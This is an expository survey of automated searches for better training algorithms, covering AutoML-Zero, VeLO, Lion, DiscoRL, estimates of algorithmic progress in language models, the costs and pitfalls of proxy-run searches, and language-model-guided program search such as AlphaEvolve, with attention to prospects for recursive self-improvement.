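A search space full of good designs makes searching easy but leaves little to discover. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead searched a space where good designs were rare. Their programs could use 65 mathematical operations, mostly of the kind taught in high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The operations included no neural networks or derivatives. They cite Lenat's and Schmidhuber's self-improving programs as forerunners, but say they dropped the requirement that a program work on itself.

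Each candidate program had three parts. *Setup* ran once at the start, *Predict* produced an answer for an example, and *Learn* could change the program's memory after it received the correct answer. All three began empty. The search kept a population of programs and repeatedly deleted the oldest, picked ten at random, copied the best of the ten and changed the copy slightly. A change could insert or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or rewrite a whole part at random.

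Testing a program had to take very little compute, because good programs were extremely rare. Even for fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ did as well as a standard method. Real and colleagues used simple tasks, such as distinguishing two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, with each photograph compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. One process on a single processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments used 10,000 such processes and generally ran for five days.

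In an easier preliminary test with a hand-picked set of operations, evolution on a single task produced a program with the correct weights written into it. This no longer worked when there were 100 tasks that needed different weights, and only then did evolution produce a program that learned the weights. It did so using backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributed to the error.

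In 13 of 20 experiments that started from empty programs, evolution produced an algorithm that classified the photographs better than a simple two-layer neural network. On the full-sized photographs, the best algorithm told two categories apart with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for the two-layer network. It included several existing techniques, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training. Evolution also adapted the algorithms to the amount of training allowed. A step size that shrinks over time appeared in all 30 experiments limited to ten passes over the data, but in only 3 of 30 with 100 passes.

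The demonstration was striking, but it gave practitioners nothing they could use. The programs could not express convolution, the sliding of filters across an image, which image networks had relied on for years. Zoph and Le's network had classified the same photographs into ten categories, a harder task, with over 96% accuracy. People also had to clean up the evolved code by hand before anyone could interpret it, and identify constants that had worked only by coincidence on the search tasks.

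### VeLO, an optimizer made of weights

Another approach is to replace the optimizer's formula with a neural network and train that network. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, did this on a scale that nobody had tried before. In place of the simple rule w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, their optimizer computes

w ← w − U(∂L/∂w, …; θ)

where U is a neural network with weights θ of its own. A tiny network with four units in each hidden layer sets the change to each weight. A larger network, one copy for each block of weights, sets the weights of the tiny ones. It takes in summaries of recent slopes, the current error and the fraction of training completed.

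This search was over possible values of θ. The researchers made small random changes to θ, trained a model to completion with each variant, and moved θ towards the variants that gave the lowest final error. They repeated this on a huge number of automatically generated tasks, including training small image classifiers, small language models and even other learned optimizers. The search used about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (TPUs are Google's AI chips), spread over four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips.

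On 83 small test tasks, each of which one chip could finish within an hour, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned step size. (AdamW is based on Adam.) VeLO was more than four times faster on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It needed no tuning, yet on more than 85% of the tasks it beat a conventional optimizer whose settings the researchers had chosen from 1,000 trials.

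VeLO lost its advantage and fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. Very few of the tasks it was trained on had involved models with even 5% of that many weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, training with VeLO was unstable. It also progressed more slowly per step than training with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though Adafactor's settings were untuned and the VeLO run used four times as much data at each step.

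VeLO was also awkward to use because, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes, the number of training steps must be set in advance. Developers often extend a run that is going well. When Metz and colleagues tested ways to extend VeLO runs on 620 tasks, continuing from where VeLO had stopped gave the worst result in 52% of them. VeLO did not displace the conventional optimizers. A Google team also searching for optimizers wrote the following year that AdamW and Adafactor were still the standard choices for most networks.

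### Lion, an optimizer short enough to read

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) represented each optimizer as a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. They evolved these programs much as AutoML-Zero did, but started from AdamW instead of an empty program. The starting point mattered, since a random search of more than 2 million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

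Each trial trained a very small model for at most 20 minutes on one TPU. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten were equivalent to programs it had already tested, so it could reuse their scores. Repeated searches brought the total to about 3,000 TPU-days, a fortieth of the compute used for VeLO, ignoring differences between chips.

The models that people wanted to train were more than 10,000 times larger than the ones used in these trials. In many searches, scores on the small models kept rising while performance on larger ones began to fall, which Chen, Liang and colleagues call *meta-overfitting*. To guard against it, they tested the most promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, and only the programs that beat the baseline there went on to tasks 100 times larger.

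They called the winner Lion. Its update for a single weight w is shown below beside AdamW's, with the usual settings and without AdamW's minor corrections. Here g is the slope of the error, m and v are running averages that start at zero, η is the step size, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weight towards zero.

| AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|
| m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g | u ← sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) |
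| v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g² | w ← w − η·(u + λ·w) |
| w ← w − η·(m/√v + λ·w) | m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g |

AdamW divides the average slope by its typical size, so a weight whose slopes keep changing direction moves only a little. If the average slope is 0.008 and the typical size is 0.04, AdamW moves the weight by 0.2η. Lion uses only the sign, +1 or −1, so it moves the weight by the full η. Because its steps are larger, Lion needs a smaller η, often about a tenth of AdamW's. Lion also mixes old and new slopes in two different proportions. The newest slope makes up 10% of the mixture that sets the step but only 1% of the running average that Lion stores, so the stored average retains much more from older slopes. When the researchers used a single mixture for both, accuracy dropped below that of ordinary optimizers.

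Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. In one case this cut the number of chips needed to train an image model from 16 to 8.

People simplified the program that the evolutionary search produced to get this rule. They removed an arcsine and a step that limited large slopes after finding that neither made a difference. The original program also divided m by √(m²), which gives the sign of m.

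Lion's gains depended on the task. It raised the accuracy of an image classifier with 87 million weights from 75.5% to 77.4% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In a larger experiment on images, it matched AdamW's accuracy with as little as a fifth of the compute. On a collection of books, it trained a language model with 336 million weights 1.5 times faster than AdamW and one with 731 million weights twice as fast. Chen, Liang and colleagues then compared Lion with Adafactor on models with 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion weights, trained on a much larger and better collection of text, and saw no difference in perplexity at any point in training. Lion's models did slightly better on a set of language tasks, but the researchers say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when data are plentiful and of high quality.

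Google used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Earlier automatically discovered optimizers had not achieved as much. When the team retested two of them from 2017, PowerSign and AddSign, both did worse than AdamW. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a review, reports that Lion's abrupt switch between +1 and −1 can prevent some models from settling, and describes a variant with a smoother function.

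A later search offers some support for the sign rule. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved optimizer that also uses signs, although it keeps parts of Adam. The search's trial runs lasted only 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence about long training runs.

### DiscoRL, a rule learned from many agents

Optimizers determine how weights move once the slopes are known, but in reinforcement learning, researchers also have to decide what the slopes should measure. An *agent*, a program that acts in an environment, might receive a reward only after hundreds of actions, and the learning rule has to determine which of them contributed to it. Most human-designed rules do this with a *value function*, a running prediction of how much reward is still to come. When Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) took up the problem in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, it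 was an open question whether a search could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

DiscoRL, which a Google DeepMind team published in *Nature* in 2025, is the strongest answer so far. Many agents play different games, and each agent produces a set of predictions with no predefined meaning as well as choosing actions. A second network, the *meta-network*, uses the agent's recent outputs and rewards to set targets for both its actions and its predictions. The agent's weights are then updated to bring its outputs closer to those targets, so the meta-network serves as the learning rule. As with VeLO, the search space consists of the weights of a network. The search uses gradients to adjust the meta-network's weights so that the agents earn more reward, rather than testing random variants.

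The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), reports that the predictions came to capture useful information about the near future. Some indicated that large rewards were coming, and others indicated how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions.

The team found the first version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, it scored 13.86 on those games and outperformed the earlier human-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale where random play counts as 0 and a human reference player as 1. Because the search had used the same games, this score doesn't show that the rule works elsewhere. Disco57 also worked on games the search had not used, which is better evidence.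 These were ProcGen, whose levels a program generates, Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, was found using a wider set of 103 environments and performed better still, so more varied experience seems to produce a better rule.

All of these environments are games or similar simulations that run quickly, can restart as often as needed and keep score automatically. An agent doing AI research, by contrast, might wait days for a single result that nobody can score exactly. For environments with fast and reliable scores, the evidence supports the cautious conclusion of Oh, Farquhar and colleagues that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

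### Who became better at searching

These searches were possible because each trial took little computing time. Each small trial in the search that found Lion took minutes on one chip, but training full-sized models with Lion took days on 512 newer chips. Three full-sized runs of two days each would have used more chip time than the entire search, which tested more than 100,000 programs.

None of the searches became meaningfully recursive. Zoph and Le's controller got better at proposing networks during a run, but only for one list of design choices and one task, and the image classifier it designed could not design networks itself. EURISKO had gone further in one respect, because heuristics from its first war-game search guided its second.

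A better optimizer comes closer to improving the search that found it, since a search for training algorithms consists mostly of training runs. If Lion made every trial run twice as fast, repeating its search would take 1,500 days of chip time instead of 3,000. But the search would still change programs at random, and it would now have to beat Lion instead of AdamW. VeLO could in principle have helped to train its successor, since its practice tasks included training other learned optimizers. But people would still have had to choose the tasks, the score and the form of the new optimizer. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu call improvement against a fixed outside measure "bounded", and every search from Zoph and Le's to DiscoRL was bounded in this sense.

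The search methods improved over these years, but researchers made the improvements. Quoc Le worked on architecture search, AutoML-Zero and Lion. Esteban Real and Chen Liang worked on the last two, and reused AutoML-Zero's evolutionary method and its check for duplicate programs in the search that found Lion.

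## How large-scale training made algorithmic gains costly, 2020–2025

The search that found Lion could test so many optimizers because its trials were tiny, but by then training runs for leading language models had become enormous. Training algorithms kept improving, and very fast by the usual measures, though much of the improvement came from better data. Much of the rest came from a few changes whose benefits grew with the size of the training run. A system looking for more such gains needs a great deal of compute to recognise them and then to use them.

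### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure a new training method by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain prediction error and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

Measuring progress directly would mean retraining old models at many sizes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked from published results instead. They gathered test scores for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, and started from a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to its size:

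L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because no model can fully predict what a person will write next. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so the formula also relates error to compute.

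Ho and colleagues then added time to the formula by assuming that each year of progress makes a model perform as if it had a fixed percentage more weights and more training text. They fitted the formula to estimate how large those percentages must be to explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in training compute over the same years improved performance even more than this algorithmic progress did.

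Under this method, any improvement that size can't explain counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after they account for labour and capital. In AI, the remainder includes the effects of better architectures and optimizers, but also those of cleaner training text and any errors in the figures for size.

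### Why the estimates disagree

Halving every eight months means the same performance takes about a third as much compute each year. Some later estimates of the yearly reduction are much larger. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, compiled several in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They include two from his own teams, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher.

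| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

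One reason for the spread is a shortage of data. A common method is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so each trend line may be based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply a 5-fold improvement each month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

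Statistical models like the 2024 one by Ho and colleagues make better use of sparse data but require stronger assumptions. Theirs assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could show that the true rate of algorithmic progress is up to nine times slower than estimated.

Estimates also differ in what they count. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. This is a more than 30-fold gain only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model, and it doesn't help anyone train the next larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, which imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, agree only by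 coincidence. Two of them concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

The newest estimate, from September 2026, is lower than all of these, and it comes from an experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the same switch in recipes. When they changed both, the gain averaged 1.57 a year.

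Patel and Han regard the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. In compute saved, however, the two together improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well short of the 44 predicted by multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7.

Beren Millidge had already argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In 2019, a typical training collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers could select pages using classifiers trained to predict which ones would improve a model. This selection is part of the training algorithm, so an AI that found a better filter would be improving itself through its training algorithm. But most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web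 crawl, and the gains from selecting within a fixed stock of text have a limit.

Patel and Han also think that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger runs possible. As models grow, the gradients used to train them can explode or vanish, and chips can run out of memory. A change that prevents such failures on a huge run may bring no gain in a small experiment.

### Where a gain of 22,000 came from

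The rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The changes that researchers can name do not easily explain a gain this large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for it by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

They began with *ablations*, in which researchers take a working system and swap one component at a time for an older version to see how much worse the system gets. Their system was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, and they measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

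| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, compared with a simple optimizer close to the basic rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the steps | Less than 1.05 |

Combining these improvements gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old components. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. It was 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7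 times expected from the separate gains.

They give the example of a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Putting one old component into a modern system therefore exaggerates how much the new component contributed. Similarly, if an automated search finds ten improvements that each pass a test separately, combining them may produce much less than the sum of their separate gains.

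The changes they could not test include better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Adding published estimates for these changes brings the total to a factor of about 76, which still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute to test whether the gain from a new method depends on scale. They defined the gain as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, one small test is enough to measure it. But if f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a small test understates the gain in a large run.

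They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting 1.9 for the error that no model can remove, they fitted these curves:

transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)  and  LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's remaining error by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. This difference compounds as compute grows. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at an error level that small models could reach easily and 29 at a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute available in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

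The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of it to enlarge the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small models in his experiments. At the scales he tested, the two rules give almost equally good results, and the results diverge only in much larger runs.

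Gundlach and colleagues then extended everything to a large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer gives a gain of 352, and rebalancing in the way Chinchilla did gives 3.7. All the other changes together give about 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. Because gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

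In this reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of eleven years of progress, and the transformer alone for 72%. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, is unexplained, though better data might explain much of it.

The main weakness of this result is that the 2023 figure extrapolates several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Every model in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves fixed at a point within the measured range, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes made up most of the gain in every version, so the ranking is more certain than the total. Also, nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, so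 better settings might narrow the gap.

Other evidence suggests that the study understates the role of scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two other studies in which the gain rises with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, Forethought also estimated that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the compute needed for a given performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that progress would still have come from the transformer.

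Scale-dependent gains make it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and discovers nothing new. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain over it. An AI system credited with "algorithmic progress" based on the LSTM comparison might have contributed only a larger training run.

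### When a small run picks the wrong recipe

A search for better training algorithms has to rely on proxy runs, and a simple calculation shows how scale-dependent gains can mislead it. Let x be the compute of a run divided by the compute of the proxy run, so that x = 1 for the proxy itself. Suppose two recipes have these reducible errors (the part of the error that better training could remove):

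recipe A: x^(−0.05)  and  recipe B: 1.02 · x^(−0.055)

| Compute, x | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| 50 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.698 |

In the proxy run, B is 2% worse, so a search that keeps only improvements discards it. B catches up when x^0.005 = 1.02, at about x = 52. In a final run 1,000 times the size of the proxy, A would need 1.34 times the compute to match B. If the final run with B costs $300 million, matching it with A would cost about $100 million more.

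Researchers can do better by testing each recipe at two or more sizes and extending the trend. B's disadvantage shrinks from 2% at x = 1 to 0.8% at x = 10, which suggests that B will eventually overtake the other recipe. But if noise shifts the second comparison by half a percentage point, the predicted crossing could move from 52 to as low as about 16 or as high as about 1,000. B is clearly the better choice for the final run if the crossing is near 16, but the two recipes are level if it is near 1,000.

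The exponents in this example differ by 0.005. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. They treat that difference as negligible, which it is over the range they tested. If the difference were real and held over a millionfold increase in compute, it would nearly double the modern transformer's advantage.

Changes can also help in a small training run but fade in a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering the training text may be one of them. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Patel and Han suggest this is because a small model has little capacity and needs to use it on good text, while a large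 one can absorb poor text and still learn from the rest. If so, their finding that data mattered more than recipes might not hold for the largest models.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, each carefully tuned, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The fastest were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Many earlier papers had reported larger speed-ups because they compared a tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW.

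An improvement may also fail to transfer between research groups, even when model size hardly changes. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in a single code base. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor or had been developed in the same code base. An AI system that searches the literature for ideas to combine would find mostly changes that don't work outside the setting where they were first tested.

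Some methods only help once models reach a certain size. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Epoch AI notes that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers who used GPT-2 as a proxy for larger models would therefore have missed its value.

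### What a search costs

The usual answer to unreliable proxies is a ladder of larger and larger tests, like the one that led to Lion. For language models at the frontier, the higher rungs are expensive. Take a company that plans a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and has 200 ideas to test:

| Step | Runs | Compute per run | Total, as a share of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 200 | 1/1,000 of the final run | 20% |
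| Second round | 10 | 1/20 of the final run | 50% |
| Whole search | 210 | | 70% |

The search uses 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, even though it trains each candidate only once per round. If the company repeated every run three times to average out the noise, the search would use more than twice as much compute as the final run.

Even then it would probably miss recipe B. If the first round is at x = 1, the second is at x = 50, just short of the point where B catches up with A. B would lose in the first round, and even if someone kept it, it would look no better than A in the second and would win only in the final run.

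Real spending on research is even higher than the example's 70 cents for every dollar of final training. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar of final training. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models.

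That 90% covered generating synthetic training data and basic research as well as testing ideas, so it is an upper limit on experimental compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* counts only the training that produced the released version as the final run, so the 90% also includes the "derisking" runs that prepare for it. The figure is an estimate for one company in one year, based on reports of OpenAI's spending and Epoch's own calculations of training costs. Economists have not settled how far extra research labour, human or artificial, could replace experiments.

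### Delays, noise and a strong baseline

The search for better algorithms takes time as well as compute, because each round of experiments has to wait for the results of the previous one. If the final run took 90 days using all the company's chips, the first round would take 18 days and the second 45, so the search and the final run together would take about five months. A system that used each finished model to design the next would get through little more than two generations a year. A company can shorten the wait by running experiments while it trains the current model, but those experiments can't use the new model's abilities.

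Noise is a serious problem because most remaining gains are small. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 lowers the reducible error by less than half a per cent. If random variation between runs is half a per cent, the luckiest of 200 changes that do nothing will on average look about 1.4% better than the baseline, roughly the same as a genuine gain of 1.17. The second round of tests exists largely to catch such cases.

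Measuring what people want from a model adds more noise than measuring its prediction error alone. Using at least three runs for each point, Patel and Han found that the later GPT-NeoX training recipe beat GPT-2's at four levels of compute but lost at the largest. They suspect that the loss was due to chance in the tests, because NeoX still had the lower prediction error on a separate collection of text.

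A new component also has to work with the rest of the pipeline, and the settings that suited the old component seldom suit the new one. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train a transformer with the simple optimizer in their ablations when they used batches of more than 128 examples. With smaller batches and other recommended settings, the gap between that optimizer and AdamW narrowed to 1.67. A fair test of one idea may require dozens of runs to find its best settings, and a search that skips this step will reject good ideas.

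The baseline is hard to beat because researchers have spent years improving it. In the Gundlach reconstruction, most changes other than the two large ones contributed less than a factor of 1.5. Some parts of training also have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, so it can be made at most twice as fast. New architectures have no such obvious limit. But if the history of the transformer is a guide, large gains are rare, and the evidence for them is weakest in small runs, where a search would first find them.

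### Reasons to expect further gains

Better training algorithms still produced large gains. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make models work through a problem before they answer. According to one estimate listed by Epoch AI, it improved early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times the training compute would have. But these models use much more compute each time they answer a question, so part of the compute burden moved from training to use. The studies by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues exclude this gain because they cover only pretraining. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms began to contribute more in 2025 than they had in 2022–2024. He points to reinforcement learning, the Muon optimizer and the greater willingness of companies such as DeepSeek to change their architectures.

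Small runs are often reliable, too. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, AdamW's advantage over the simpler optimizer stayed about the same as models grew, so a small run would have measured it correctly, at least within the range of sizes they tested. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. This regularity helps developers predict how a single recipe will perform in a larger run. Choosing between two recipes that differ by 1% or 2% is harder, but a developer who tests both at several sizes has a reasonable chance of choosing correctly.

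Automated search may be better suited to improving data than architectures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that many past improvements in training text look like things an automated researcher could find by filtering the text in a new way, training a model on it and checking how well the model scores. If better data brought most of the gains since 2019, an AI that could only run many simple experiments might still make useful progress.

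The supply of compute keeps growing. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. More compute allows larger experiments, which make scale-dependent gains easier to see. Forethought observes that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale.

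More compute makes it easier to fit a search alongside the final run only if final runs grow more slowly than total compute. That seems to have happened with GPT-5, whose final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although its total development probably took more compute. If final runs grow as fast as total compute, testing 200 candidates, each at a thousandth of the final scale, will still take a fifth as much compute as the final run.

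## Language models that propose better algorithms, 2023–2025

The evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random. Starting in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind kept the rest of the method but had a language model write the changes. This made the search efficient enough to work on production code, including some of the code that trains Google's models.

### From random edits to informed ones

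A language model has trained on huge amounts of code and many machine learning papers, so the changes it proposes can span several lines and have a reason behind them, unlike random mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) notes that evolutionary methods used to depend on handwritten rules for changing programs, and that these rules are hard to design. With a language model, nobody has to list the permitted changes in advance.

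Using a language model to propose algorithms eases the earlier trade-off between a search space full of good designs and one broad enough to contain unexpected ones. A language model can write almost any program, and most of what it writes is at least sensible. However, it is probably biased towards ideas that are already common in its training text.

Better guesses also allow more thorough testing of each one. Suppose one in 100,000 random edits improves a program, compared with one in 100 of a model's edits. For the same amount of computation per improvement, the search that uses the model can use 1,000 times as much computation to test each edit.

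*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind. Language models often produce statements that are plausible but false, so FunSearch ran every program the model wrote and judged it only by its score. It beat the best known results on some mathematical problems. However, it could evolve only a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It used millions of samples from a small model, and larger models brought no benefit.

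### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so each test can run for hours on AI chips.

The user supplies a working program, which may be crude, and an evaluation function that runs it and returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. AlphaEvolve can change the network and its training settings, and the evaluation function returns the trained network's accuracy.

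Each cycle starts from the *program database*, which stores earlier programs with their scores and outputs. AlphaEvolve picks one program to improve, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with instructions on how to propose a change and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. In the classifier example, the prompt includes an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model can also write extra instructions for itself, which evolve in a separate database, a small example of improvement through context within a search for better code.

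The model replies with a *diff*, a list of edits that each quote the lines to replace and give the new ones. In the example, it increases the number of main blocks in the network from three to six and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, whose weight decay should help the larger network handle new images. A search that changed one instruction at a time might take a very long time to find that combination. For this step, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and produced many candidates, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ones.

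AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and runs the evaluation function. Users can set this up as a *cascade* of increasingly difficult tests, in which a program advances only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. If the full test takes 100 hours of computing, and a one-hour test first eliminates 90% of candidates, screening 1,000 candidates takes 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity.

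The new program goes into the database with its scores. If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the population would soon consist of close variants of one program. The design of the database therefore draws on two older methods. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each of many types, such as the best short program and the best long one. Island models keep several populations that evolve mostly separately. A program that is mediocre overall can then stay in the database long enough for later programs to reuse a useful idea from it.

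Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. In a search for matrix-multiplication algorithms, results got worse when the model always started from the same program, when the prompt contained no background, when the model could not write its own instructions, and when AlphaEvolve used only a small model. The last result matters for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models.

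### Results that affect AI training

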